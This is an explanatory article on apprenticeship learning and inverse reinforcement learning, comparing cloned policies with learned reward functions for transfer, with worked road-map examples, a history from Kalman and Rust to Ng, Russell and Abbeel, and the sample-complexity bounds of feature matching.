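# Apprenticeship learning and the reward function as the transferable representation of a task

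## Representing a task by a policy or by a reward function

Apprenticeship learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns a task from recordings of an expert performing it, such as a driver merging onto a motorway or a pilot flying a model helicopter. The system can copy the expert's behaviour, or it can infer the expert's goal and work out its own behaviour from that. Since 1998, researchers have argued that it is better to learn the goal, because it can be described more briefly than the behaviour, is more robust, and transfers more easily to new environments.

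Demonstrations are attractive because aims are hard to state in numbers. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use highway driving as an example. A driver trades off following distance, speed, distance from the kerb and from pedestrians, perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane, and a reluctance to keep changing lanes. A programmer would have to assign a weight to each of these, which is much harder than showing someone how to drive. Abbeel and Ng remark that they drive competently themselves but could not confidently specify the weights.

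### The decision problem

Both ways of learning can be defined exactly using a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of a task that unfolds step by step. At each step, the agent is in some state and picks an action, and the probability of each possible next state depends only on the current state and action. Abbeel and Ng's version of the model has six parts: a set of states, a set of actions, the transition probabilities (the dynamics), a discount factor γ, a distribution over start states, and a reward function that scores the states. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also allow reward functions that score a state and action together, or a whole transition from one state to the next.

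The discount factor sets how much the future counts. A reward t steps ahead has the weight γ^t, so with γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its face value. A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, the action to take or a probability for each action. The value of a policy is the discounted reward that it collects on average:

V = E[R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …]

A value function gives this total for each state the agent might start from. An optimal policy does at least as well as every other policy from every state. Reinforcement learning is the family of methods that find good policies from rewards, often by trial and error.

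Abbeel and Ng point out that one can compute the value function and the optimal policy exactly from the reward function and the dynamics. A policy therefore depends on both the goal and the environment, and someone who has only the policy cannot easily adapt it to a different goal or environment. This is the main argument for learning rewards.

### What the learner takes from a demonstration

A demonstration is a recorded sequence of the expert's states and actions. Behaviour cloning uses ordinary supervised learning to train a policy to predict the expert's action from the state. For policies that output probabilities, *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning in robots and other embodied systems, gives the usual objective as minimising the negative log-likelihood of the demonstrated actions, which means making the expert's choices as probable as possible under the policy. The method needs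 no reward function or model of the dynamics. However, a policy with low error on the recordings may still fail in states that they do not cover, and small errors can build up over a run and carry the agent into those states.

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) as the problem of extracting a reward function from observed optimal behaviour. Given an expert's demonstrations and a decision process without its reward function, the learner looks for a reward function that would explain what the expert did. A planner or a reinforcement learning algorithm then turns that reward into a policy. To keep the search manageable, the learner usually assumes a form for the reward, such as a neural network or a weighted sum of features (measurable properties of a state, such as whether a car has collided or which lane it is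 in).

"Apprenticeship learning" has a broad and a narrow meaning. Abbeel and Ng use it broadly, for any learning from an expert, and treat "imitation learning" and "learning from demonstration" as synonyms. In this sense, cloning and IRL are both forms of apprenticeship learning. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) likewise covers both in its chapter on imitation learning.

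Other researchers use "apprenticeship learning" only for methods that produce a policy. Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011) make the distinction most clearly in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, where IRL is meant to find a proxy for the expert's reward function and apprenticeship learning is meant to find a policy that performs well under the expert's reward function. In *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization* (2016), the learner must do at least as well as the expert on an unknown cost function (a reward function with its sign reversed) from a given class, and *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization* (2025) still uses the term for this set-up. Jordan Alexander's 2018 explainer in The Gradient, *Learning from humans*, goes further and contrasts apprenticeship learning, which it describes as learning a policy directly,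 with IRL. A paper with "apprenticeship learning" in its title may therefore not provide a reusable reward function. The broad meaning is more useful for comparing policies with reward functions because it covers methods that produce either.

(The two routes can also meet in one algorithm. *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods* (2012) searches for a reward function whose near-optimal policy matches the expert's recorded choices. The hope is to recover the expert's policy and still generalise well to parts of the state space that the expert avoided.)

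### What can change between the expert's world and the learner's

The source environment is where the expert made the recordings, and the target environment is where the learner must act. Even when the task, and therefore the true reward function, is the same in both, other parts of the decision process can differ, and these differences do not all cause the same problems.

A policy that is optimal in every state remains optimal when the agent starts in a new state. But the learner doesn't have a complete policy, only recordings of the expert's actions in the states the expert visited. As a baseline for their experiments, Abbeel and Ng used a crude copy of the expert that repeats the expert's action in those states and acts at random elsewhere.

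New dynamics are worse, because even a complete and perfect copy of the expert's policy can now be wrong. The expert chose an action in a given state because of where it led, and it may now lead somewhere else. Arora and Doshi's main argument for rewards is that even slight changes to the environment, such as a different level of noise in the transitions, are likely to make a learned policy unusable, while the reward function still applies. They add that when the learner's world contains extra states, the reward function probably only needs to be extended to them. But someone has to know how the expert would have scored states the expert never saw. This can be easy if the reward is built from features, since a feature such as a collision applies on any road, but it is guesswork if the reward is a table of scores.

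Changing the discount factor can change an agent's behaviour even if the environment and the rewards stay the same. Suppose an agent can take a reward of 4 now or a reward of 10 four steps later. With γ = 0.9, the later reward is worth 10 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 6.6 now, so the agent waits. With γ = 0.5, it is worth about 0.6, so the agent takes the 4. An expert's policy for γ = 0.9 is therefore a poor one for a learner with γ = 0.5, though both have the same reward function.

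Finally, the learner may have a different body or set of actions from the expert, as when a lorry learns from a car or a two-fingered gripper learns from a human hand. The expert's policy may then call for actions that the learner cannot perform. A reward function that scores states still applies, because the score does not depend on how the agent reached the state, but one that scores actions gives no value for actions the expert did not have.

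### The bridge

For example, suppose one-way roads lead from a start S to a goal G. The route over the bridge takes 2 steps, from S to the bridge B and from B to G. The detour takes 4 steps. Each step has a reward of −1, and reaching G adds 10. An episode lasts at most 10 steps, and there is no discounting (γ = 1).

Working backwards from G gives the value function. At B one step remains, so B is worth 10 − 1 = 9, and taking the bridge road from S is worth 9 − 1 = 8. The three points along the detour are worth 9, 8 and 7, counting back from G, so taking the detour from S is worth 6. The expert crosses the bridge and earns 8.

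One learner clones the expert's policy, which is to take the bridge road at S and go on at B. Another learner recovers the reward function and plans with it. Both earn a reward of 8, and no test on the old roads could distinguish them.

Then the bridge closes, so that taking the bridge road leaves the agent at S. The clone knows S well, so it copies the expert and takes the bridge road. It loses 1 on each of ten attempts and ends with −10. The other learner still has the right rewards, and its new map shows that the bridge is closed. It takes the detour and earns 6.

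Milder changes to the crossing give milder results:

| Bridge | Cloned policy earns | Learner that replans earns |
|---|---|---|
| Open, 2 steps | 8 | 8 |
| Slow, 3 steps | 7 | 7 |
| Very slow, 5 steps | 5 | 6 |
| Closed | −10 | 6 |

The clone still does as well as possible on the slow bridge, because the expert's choice is still the best one there. Arora and Doshi's "likely" is too strong as a general rule, because a change in the dynamics hurts a copied policy only when it changes which action is best. The size of the loss then depends on what the old action now leads to.

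### What the example assumes

The replanning learner had three advantages that real learners often lack.

The learner had the correct reward function. But many reward functions explain the same behaviour, and the demonstrations might equally have led it to an estimate that is correct except for a spurious bonus of 3 for taking the bridge road. That estimate predicts the expert's route perfectly while the bridge is open. Once the bridge is closed, ten failed attempts to take it score 20 under the estimate, while the best plan that reaches G scores 18. The learner therefore stays at S and earns a true reward of −10, like the clone.

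The agent that planned from the reward function also knew the new dynamics. Without a new map, it would have to discover the closure by trying the bridge, and each failed attempt would reduce its return by 1. It would earn 5 if it took the detour after one attempt and 0 after six, and after a seventh it would have no time left to reach G. Learning the dynamics is often feasible. The Gradient describes an algorithm that estimates the transition probabilities from recorded trials, computes the best policy for the estimated model, tests it, adds the new trial to the data and repeats until the results come close to the expert's. But this requires trials in the target environment, and a failed trial with a helicopter is more serious than a failed attempt to cross the bridge. The clone would also earn 6 if it were retrained on one new demonstration recorded after the closure. In practice, the choice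 often depends on whether it is easier to collect new demonstrations or to learn a new model and plan with it.

Planning took little computation on the road map, which has only six places. Arora and Doshi list computation among the central difficulties of IRL, since the amount required tends to grow disproportionately with the size of the problem. In *Between Imitation and Intention Learning*, MacGlashan and Littman (2015) note that a copied policy maps states to actions with little computation, while learning the expert's intention gives better behaviour in novel states but may require computationally intensive planning. As a compromise, they propose a form of IRL that looks only a few steps ahead. In several test domains, a short horizon greatly reduced the computation needed for planning and still generalised better than imitation did. How short the horizon can safely be depends on the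 task. On the road map, with the true reward function and the bridge closed, a planner that looks three steps ahead calculates a total reward of −3 for every choice of actions, so it has no basis for preferring the detour. It has to look four steps ahead to include the reward of 10 at G.

Babeş-Vroman and colleagues found another drawback of learning a reward function when they compared two versions of a linear program in a simulated 16-by-16 grid. The original version returns a policy, while the variant returns reward weights. The variant could generalise to states the expert had not visited, but deriving a policy from the reward was less stable than optimising the policy directly.

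### Three claims in one phrase

Abbeel and Ng wrote that the whole field of reinforcement learning presupposes that the reward function is the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". This presupposition contains three claims, and each needs different evidence.

The reward function in the example is succinct. It consists of two numbers, the penalty for each step and the reward at G. In a town with 10,000 junctions it would still be two numbers, while a table of the best turn at each junction would have 10,000 entries. But this comparison leaves out the map of the same 10,000 junctions and the planner, both of which are needed to turn the two numbers into behaviour. A policy can also be short, such as "Follow the signs to G".

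Robustness concerns the source environment, where the agent may take a wrong turn or learn from flawed or sparse recordings. If the agent strayed onto a detour with side streets, off the expert's route, a clone would have no recorded action to copy, while a learner with the reward function could plan its way to G. Reward functions can also be fragile, however. Arora and Doshi warn that two reward functions that differ for only a few states and actions may produce considerably different behaviour.

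Transfer has to be measured in the target environment with the true reward function. The natural measure is the gap between the highest total reward anyone could earn there and what the learner earns. With the bridge closed, the highest total is 6. The clone falls short of it by 16, and the learner with the correct reward reaches it. The answers to the three questions can differ for the same reward function. The estimate with the spurious bonus consists of only three numbers and lets the learner recover from any wrong turn while the bridge is open, but when the bridge closes, that learner falls short by 16, as the clone does.

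## Where the claim came from (1964–2000)

### Control engineers

Engineers tried to find the goal behind a behaviour decades before machine learning researchers did. In *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control* (1963), Bellman and Kalaba asked which criteria would make a given policy optimal under a system's constraints, and solved some simple cases. Rudolf Kalman asked the same question about linear controllers in 1964. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) credits Kalman with the first formulation of the IRL problem, though Bellman and Kalaba's paper came a year earlier.

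Kalman wanted to find every cost function for which a given controller is optimal. To get a complete answer, he assumed a linear system, a controller that responds in fixed proportion to the measured state, a single control input and a quadratic cost. In the smallest such case, an error x grows at the rate ax unless a control u pushes it back, so dx/dt = ax + u. The controller sets u = −kx, where k is its gain. The cost adds up qx² + u² over time, and q sets how much errors matter compared with effort. For a known q, the best gain is

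k = a + √(a² + q)

Solving for q answers the inverse question:

q = k² − 2ak

Suppose a = 1. An engineer who observes a gain of 3 can infer that q = 3. A gain of 1.5 would also shrink the error, but it gives q = −0.75, which would reward errors. So some controllers that work are not optimal for any sensible cost of this form.

The inferred cost becomes useful when the system changes. If a rises to 2, the best gain for q = 3 is 4.65. Starting from an error of 1, the total cost is 4.65 with this gain and 6 with the old gain of 3. If a rises to 3, the old gain no longer shrinks the error and its cost grows without limit, while the best gain has a cost of 6.46. The inference worked because the engineer had already assumed that the cost was quadratic and that effort had a weight of 1, which left only one number to find.

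### Economists

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas made a similar argument about people. Households and firms choose their decision rules in response to government policy (here meaning an intervention such as a tax, not an agent's rule for acting). When the government changes its policy, they change their rules, so a statistical summary of their past behaviour is a poor guide to the effects of a reform. Lucas proposed estimating what stays the same, such as preferences, and calculating the new behaviour from that.

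*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares the statistical summaries to imitation learning and the models of preferences to IRL. Its example is Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The tax has varied so little that past behaviour is almost no guide to how Danes would respond to a lower one. In 2022, Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues estimated the preferences of Danish car owners and simulated other tax rates. They found that a lower tax on new cars, combined with a higher tax on petrol, could make most citizens better off, raise more revenue from cars and reduce carbon dioxide emissions. These are model predictions, so their accuracy depends on how well the preferences were estimated.

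Rawat and Rust add that statistical summaries can predict the effects of some reforms if past policies varied enough. Similarly, a clone could learn to take the detour if its demonstrations included days when the bridge was open and days when it was closed, and if its inputs included the state of the bridge. The economists' case for preferences is strongest when the new conditions have no precedent.

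John Rust, the second author of that survey, had applied the idea to individual decisions in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (1987). The study modelled the choices of Harold Zurcher, who was in charge of maintenance at a bus company and had to decide when to replace engines. One obstacle was that an optimal policy normally prescribes a single action in each state, while real people make different choices in what looks to a researcher like the same state. Rust therefore assumed that the decision-maker also responds to passing influences that the researcher cannot see. If these influences follow a particular distribution (the extreme value distribution), the probability of each action is

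π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/σ) / Σ exp(Q(s,a′)/σ)

Q(s,a) is the value of taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards, σ is the scale of the hidden influences, and the sum runs over all available actions a′. With two options and σ = 1, the manager chooses the better option 73% of the time if it is worth 1 more than the other, and 88% of the time if it is worth 2 more. A researcher can also work backwards from a frequency of 88% to infer that the values differ by 2.

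To estimate the reward function, the researcher tries candidates, solves the decision problem for each, and keeps the one that makes the recorded choices most probable. Rust could then calculate how often Zurcher would replace engines at prices he had never faced. Machine learning researchers later reached the same formula for choice probabilities by assuming that the expert is soft-optimal. They attribute the randomness in the choices to the expert rather than, as Rust did, to factors the researcher cannot observe.

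### Russell's version of the problem

In *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (1998), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, brought the inverse problem into machine learning. He imagined an observer who has a model of an agent's environment and a record of what the agent sensed and how it behaved in a variety of circumstances. The observer's task is to determine the reward function that the agent is optimising.

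One of Russell's reasons was scientific. Researchers were using reinforcement learning to model how animals learn, but they could not see an animal's reward function and had to guess it. He cited models of foraging bees and of birds learning to sing. He also cited two studies of why horses switch from a trot to a gallop. One was about the energy used in running and the other about a mechanical trigger, and they suggest different answers to what a horse is trying to minimise. Often the observer knows which factors matter but not how the agent weighs them. For example, a bee may be trading off nectar against distance and danger.

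His other reason was apprenticeship learning, in which the expert's reward function could be a step towards performing the task. The abstract also cites work by two economists: Thomas Sargent's 1978 study of firms' demand for labour, and Rust's paper on whether people behave according to the principle of optimality behind dynamic programming.

The "variety of circumstances" matters for transfer. Recordings of drivers after the bridge closed, for example, would help show whether they like the bridge itself or just want to reach G. But the mathematical problem that Russell and Andrew Ng solved two years later has only one environment.

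### Every reward that explains a policy

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* begins with the easiest case, in which the observer knows the dynamics and the expert's action in every state. If there are finitely many states and the reward depends only on the state, the expert's policy is optimal exactly when, for every alternative action a,

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

- R is a column of numbers, the reward in each state.
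- P₁ is a table with one row for each state, which gives the probabilities of the next states if the agent takes the expert's action. (To keep the notation simple, Ng and Russell rename the actions so that the expert's action is number 1 everywhere.)
- Pₐ is the same table for the alternative action a.
- γ is the discount factor and I is the identity matrix, which leaves any column unchanged when multiplied by it.
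- The inequality must hold separately for every state.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides by Oh, proves the condition in a few steps from the usual condition for an optimal policy. Let V be the column of values that the expert's policy earns from each state. Each value is the reward in the current state plus the discounted average value of the next state, so V = R + γP₁V. Solving for V gives V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R. The expert's action is at least as good as action a if R + γP₁V ≥ R + γPₐV. Cancelling R and dividing by γ leaves (P₁ − Pₐ)V ≥ 0. Substituting for V gives the condition (P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

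If every reward is zero, both sides of the comparison are zero and the condition holds for any policy. The zero reward is therefore always a solution, and it is as succinct as a reward function can be, but it is useless for planning. There are many other solutions. In a task that never ends, giving every state the same reward also makes all policies optimal. Multiplying a solution by a positive number gives another solution, as does adding two solutions together.

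### Choosing among the solutions

To choose among the solutions, Ng and Russell preferred rewards that made the expert's action beat the next best action by as wide a margin as possible, as The Gradient explains. They also preferred small rewards, with none in most states. They limited the size of each reward, since otherwise scaling up the rewards could widen the margin forever. They then maximised the sum of the margins minus a penalty, λ times the sum of the absolute rewards. This is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently.

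These preferences are reasonable, but they do not always select a reward that transfers. On the road map from the previous section, the only choice is at S, between the bridge B and the first of three points on the detour, D₁, D₂ and D₃. Suppose that γ = 0.9, that rewards depend on the state and lie between −1 and 1, and that the episode ends at G. The true reward is 1 at G and 0 everywhere else. The margin between B and D₁ is

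R(B) − R(D₁) − 0.9R(D₂) − 0.81R(D₃) + 0.171R(G)

The reward at G has little effect on the margin because both roads lead there, and the bridge only gets there sooner. The linear program gives a state a non-zero reward only if its coefficient in this sum, ignoring the sign, is larger than λ:

| Penalty λ | B | D₁ | D₂ | D₃ | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
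| 0.95 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The expert's route is optimal under all four rewards. But when the bridge closes, a learner with any of the first three prefers to wait at S, where it earns nothing, because the detour's total reward is negative. The zero reward gives the learner no reason to go anywhere. With the true reward, the learner would take the detour.

This map is a hard test for the method because the expert makes only one decision. An expert who chooses a direction in every cell of a grid gives the learner many more inequalities, which can rule out many wrong rewards.

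Ng and Russell gave two more algorithms for harder cases. If there are infinitely many states, the learner looks for the weights of a reward built from features. It cannot check an inequality for every state, so it checks a sample. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) explain that the algorithm penalises violations rather than forbidding them because there may be no weights that satisfy all the inequalities.

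The third algorithm needs only recorded runs of the expert's policy. It starts with a random policy and finds weights under which the expert outscores it by as much as possible. It then computes the best policy for those weights, adds this to the policies that the expert has to outscore, and repeats. The Brown University slides describe it as not very practical or efficient but still an important first step. (Abbeel and Ng's 2004 algorithm has a similar loop.)

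The experiments in the 2000 paper were small. Ng and Russell used a 5-by-5 grid with one rewarded cell, a continuous version of the grid, and the "mountain car", a standard problem in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. They compared the recovered rewards with the true ones. On the continuous grid, they also measured how often the policy computed from the recovered reward and the optimal policy chose different actions, and how much true reward each earned. They made all of these comparisons in the environment where the expert had acted, with the same dynamics, so the experiments did not test transfer.

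### The sentence and its status

Researchers usually, and correctly, credit Ng and Russell's 2000 paper with the sentence that calls the reward function, rather than "the policy", the most succinct, robust and transferable definition of a task. Abbeel and Ng repeated it in 2004 but extended the comparison to "rather than the policy or the value function". Both papers describe the claim as a presupposition of reinforcement learning. The Gradient quotes the sentence from the 2000 paper but leaves out that part, which makes the claim look like something Ng and Russell had established.

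Ng and Russell's own suggestion was more cautious. Rawat and Rust quote them as saying that the reward function "often provides a much more parsimonious description of behavior". This is a claim only about succinctness, and "often" allows for exceptions.

There was some evidence for the claim. Abbeel and Ng mention studies of movement in which a simple reward function, usually handwritten, was enough to explain complicated behaviour. In 1984 Neville Hogan explained limb movements in primates by assuming that the animal minimises jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. In 1989 Yoji Uno and colleagues explained human arm movements by assuming that the arm minimises changes in torque. Each rule is much shorter than a list of the movements it explains. But the two rules involve different quantities, so even a short and successful explanation may not be the right one.

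Later teachers have repeated only parts of the sentence. Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) still call it a presupposition but omit "robust". In *CSC2626 Imitation Learning for Robotics*, Casas says IRL assumes that the reward is the most "concise and transferable" definition. Both versions include transferability, although the 2000 experiments gave no evidence for it.

### Potential shaping

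A year before the IRL paper, Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell proved a theorem that bears directly on transfer, in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). A programmer who wants an agent to reach a distant goal may give it a small bonus for each step closer. But if steps away from the goal carry no penalty, the agent can collect bonuses forever by pacing back and forth. Ng, Harada and Russell asked which bonuses the programmer can add without changing the optimal policy.

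Their answer was to give each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and to pay a bonus for the change in potential whenever the agent moves from s to the next state s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

To see why this is safe, add up the discounted bonuses over a run through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels with −γΦ(s₁) from the second, γ²Φ(s₂) cancels with −γ²Φ(s₂) from the third, and so on. After T steps, only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero as T grows. The total for every run from s₀ therefore changes by −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent does, so the best policy is still the best.

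Lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh state that a bonus preserves the optimal policy if and only if it has this form. The "only if" means that no other form is guaranteed to preserve the policy when the task is unknown. A bonus of another form may be harmless in a particular environment, but it changes the optimal policy for some combination of environment and reward.

The theorem means an IRL learner that sees only optimal behaviour cannot distinguish the true reward from a shaped version of it. This ambiguity is harmless in the source environment but can cause problems elsewhere, depending on how the learner stores the reward.

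The cancellation works for each run separately, whatever the dynamics. If the learner stores the bonus as a rule about the state the agent actually reaches, the bonus remains harmless in any environment. But many methods store a score for each state and action, r(s,a), which includes the bonus averaged over the possible next states using the old transition probabilities. Rawat and Rust point out that two such rewards that explained the same behaviour under the old probabilities can lead to different behaviour under new ones.

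The bridge example shows the difference. Its original rewards are −1 for each step and 10 for reaching G, with no discounting. If the bridge has a potential of 3 and every other place has a potential of 0, taking the bridge road earns an extra 3 and leaving the bridge subtracts 3, so the expert's total is still 8. But if the learner stores the extra 3 as a reward for the action of taking the bridge road, it still earns the bonus on each failed attempt after the bridge closes. It never loses the bonus, because it never gets onto the bridge and so never leaves it. It makes ten failed attempts, just like the learner with the spurious bonus in the previous section. If it had stored the 3 as a bonus for arriving at the bridge, a failed attempt would earn nothing extra and it would take the detour.

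Rawat and Rust give an extreme case, in which the reward for a soft-optimal expert with σ = 1 is the logarithm of the expert's own action probabilities, r(s,a) = log π(a|s). This reward fits the behaviour perfectly and differs from the true reward only by a shaping term averaged over the old dynamics. In Rust's model, the value of a state is the logarithm of the sum of exp Q(s,a) over the actions. If all future states have value 0, then Q(s,a) equals log π(a|s), so the exponentials are the expert's probabilities. These sum to 1, and the logarithm of 1 is 0, so the current state also has value 0. This holds for any transition probabilities. A learner that plans with this reward and chooses its actions by Rust's formula therefore follows the expert's old policy in every environment, as a clone would.

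## Apprenticeship learning through a reward function (2004–2007)

Ng and Russell had tried to pick one reward function from the many that explain an expert's behaviour. In 2004, Abbeel and Ng showed that a learner can perform well without identifying the right one. Their algorithm finds a policy that earns about as much as the expert's under every reward function in a large class, so the learner does about as well as the expert if the true reward function belongs to that class.

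### Feature expectations

The class consists of weighted sums of features. A designer supplies k features, each with a value between 0 and 1 in every state. The true reward is

R*(s) = w*·φ(s) = w*₁φ₁(s) + w*₂φ₂(s) + … + w*ₖφₖ(s)

Here φ(s) is the list of feature values in state s, and w* is the list of true weights, which the learner does not know. The absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1, so every reward lies between −1 and 1.

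The feature expectations of a policy π are the discounted totals of each feature that it produces on average:

μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …]

Because the reward is a weighted sum of the features, the value of a policy is the same weighted sum of its feature expectations, V(π) = w*·μ(π). On the road map from the earlier sections, suppose that the features mark the bridge, the three points on the detour, and the goal, and that γ = 0.9. The two routes then have these feature expectations:

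| Route | Bridge | Detour | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over the bridge | 0.90 | 0 | 0.81 |
| Detour | 0 | 2.44 | 0.66 |

If the true reward is 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, the weights are (0, 0, 1), so the bridge route earns 0.81 and the detour earns 0.66.

Two policies with the same feature expectations earn the same reward whatever the weights are. An approximate match is enough for an approximate guarantee. Suppose the learner's feature expectations are within a distance ε of the expert's, μ_E. For any permitted weights w, the difference in value is

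|w·μ(π) − w·μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖₂ × ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖₂ ≤ 1 × ε

The first step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits a weighted sum of differences to the length of the weight vector times the length of the difference vector. The second step holds because a vector of weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1 also has a length of at most 1.

The proof doesn't require the expert to be optimal. It also doesn't require the learner to know w*, which is why Gammelli and colleagues present feature matching as a reformulation of the IRL problem. The learner can estimate μ_E by averaging the discounted feature totals over the expert's recordings. As *Maximum Entropy Semi-Supervised Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, many policies can match the expert's feature expectations, and maximum-entropy IRL later offered a way to choose among them.

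### The max-margin loop

To find a matching policy, the learner needs a model of the dynamics and a planner that can compute the best policy for any weights. Abbeel and Ng's max-margin algorithm uses a loop like the one in Ng and Russell's third algorithm:

1. Choose any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights, with a length of at most 1, under which the expert outscores every policy found so far by the widest margin, t.
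3. If t is at most ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, compute the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection and go back to step 2.

Step 2, the IRL step, uses the same calculation as a support vector machine, which separates two groups of points by the widest possible gap. Here one group contains only the expert's feature expectations, and the other contains those of the policies found so far.

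When the loop stops, for any permitted reward weights, at least one collected policy earns at most ε less than the expert. This includes the true reward, but the algorithm does not identify which policy meets the bound for it. A designer can inspect the policies and choose one, or a program can calculate the mixture of policies whose feature expectations are closest to the expert's. To follow a mixture, the learner draws one policy at random at the start of each run and follows it throughout.

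### The projection method

Abbeel and Ng also gave a simpler version that does not need an optimiser for step 2. It keeps one mixture and sets the new weights to the expert's feature expectations minus the mixture's. It then finds the best policy for these weights and moves the mixture's feature expectations along the line towards the new policy's, stopping at the point closest to the expert's.

Suppose an imperfect expert takes the bridge on 70% of runs and the detour on the rest. The expert's feature expectations are (0.63, 0.73, 0.76). If the learner starts with the detour, subtracting its feature expectations from the expert's gives the weights (0.63, −1.71, 0.11), which reward the bridge and penalise the detour. The best policy for these weights always takes the bridge. The point closest to the expert is 70% of the way along the line from the detour to the bridge, so the new mixture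 takes the bridge on 70% of runs. The loop stops because this mixture matches the expert exactly.

The mixture copies the expert's mistakes and earns 0.76, as the expert does. But the collection also contains the policy that always takes the bridge, which earns 0.81, so a designer who inspects the policies might pick one that earns more than the expert.

Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues showed in *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* (2019) that the projection method is equivalent to a 1956 optimisation method by Marguerite Frank and Philip Wolfe. They also proposed a faster variant that can remove weight from unhelpful earlier policies in the mixture. The number of iterations it needs grows in proportion to log(1/ε), while the original bound grows slightly faster than 1/ε².

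### How many iterations and demonstrations

Abbeel and Ng's first theorem states that both versions of their algorithm stop after at most

n = O( k/((1−γ)²ε²) × log(k/((1−γ)ε)) )

iterations, where O means "up to a constant factor". The proof shows that each iteration shrinks the distance to the expert by at least a fixed proportion until it falls to ε. That proportion can be tiny. With k = 10, γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, it is about 0.05%, which gives a worst case of about 6,900 iterations. In their driving experiment, Abbeel and Ng used 30.

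Their second theorem covers the error from estimating the expert's feature expectations from m recordings. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner earns at least the expert's total minus ε if

m ≥ 2k/(ε(1−γ))² × log(2k/δ)

For the same k, γ and ε, with δ = 0.05, the theorem requires about 12,000 recordings, because the first factor is 20/0.1² = 2,000 and the logarithm of 400 is about 6. The largest total any policy could earn is 1/(1−γ) = 10, so ε = 1 allows an error of a tenth of that. Halving the permitted error would quadruple the number of recordings, and doubling the number of features instead would raise it to about 27,000.

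The number of states does not appear in the formula, and according to Kathy Ge's lecture slides on Abbeel and Ng, the complexity of the expert's policy does not matter either. If the features stay the same, a town with 10,000 junctions requires no more recordings than a town with 100. This supports the claim that reward functions are succinct, because the learner has to estimate only k totals from the recordings instead of an action for every state.

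In *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007), Syed and Schapire proved a tighter bound for a related algorithm, with the number of features appearing only inside the logarithm. For 64 features and the same γ, ε and δ, Abbeel and Ng's formula gives about 100,000 recordings and Syed and Schapire's gives about 14,000, if the learner's planning is exact and the recordings are long enough. After corresponding with Abbeel, Syed and Schapire believed that the tighter analysis also applied to the projection method.

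All these figures assume that the learner already knows the dynamics. Syed and Schapire also sketched the case where it must estimate them from the expert's demonstrations. The learner uses its estimates only for actions that the expert took often, and treats all others as leading to a dead end. The number of demonstrations that guarantees good performance then grows with the cube of the number of states. So the savings in demonstrations depend on knowing the dynamics from another source.

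They also depend on having the right features. Abbeel and Ng show that if the true reward is not quite a weighted sum of the features, the extra loss is at most proportional to the largest approximation error in any state. That error can be large. A learner without a feature for pedestrians could match the expert on lanes and collisions with cars while driving into people. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) describe this as a general weakness of the early methods, since matching the features may not reproduce the expert's behaviour if no reward in the class explains it well.

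### The gridworld

Abbeel and Ng tested how many demonstrations the algorithm needed on grids of 128 by 128 cells. The agent could move in four directions, but 30% of its attempts resulted in a random move. They divided each grid into 64 square regions and gave each region a 10% chance of having a positive reward. The learner had one feature for each region and recordings of an optimal expert.

They compared the algorithm with three ways of copying the policy:

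- A direct copy acted at random wherever it had no recorded action.
- A random regional policy chose each action as often as the expert had chosen it in that region.
- A majority regional policy always took the expert's most common action in the region.

The reward-based learner came close to the expert's performance after a few recordings, far fewer than the other methods needed. The regional policies did better than the direct copy when recordings were scarce, because they generalised from one cell to its neighbours. But they never reached the expert's level, since the best direction can vary within a region. The reward-based learner needed even fewer recordings when it was told which regions had rewards, though not how large the rewards were.

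For comparison, the theorem requires about 100,000 recorded demonstrations for a problem of this kind (k = 64, γ = 0.99, δ = 0.05 and an error of a tenth of the largest possible total). The formula covers the worst case, so it is a poor guide to how many a typical task needs.

The set-up favoured the reward-based learner, which had features that fitted the true reward exactly, the correct dynamics and an exact planner. The direct copy could not generalise at all. Abbeel and Ng also scored the algorithm by the best policy in its collection, which a user could not identify for certain without knowing the true reward. A better method of copying, such as a classifier that used the position within each region, might have narrowed the gap. Still, the experiment shows that a learner that can plan can use a few numbers about the expert's goals in place of a great many examples of the expert's actions.

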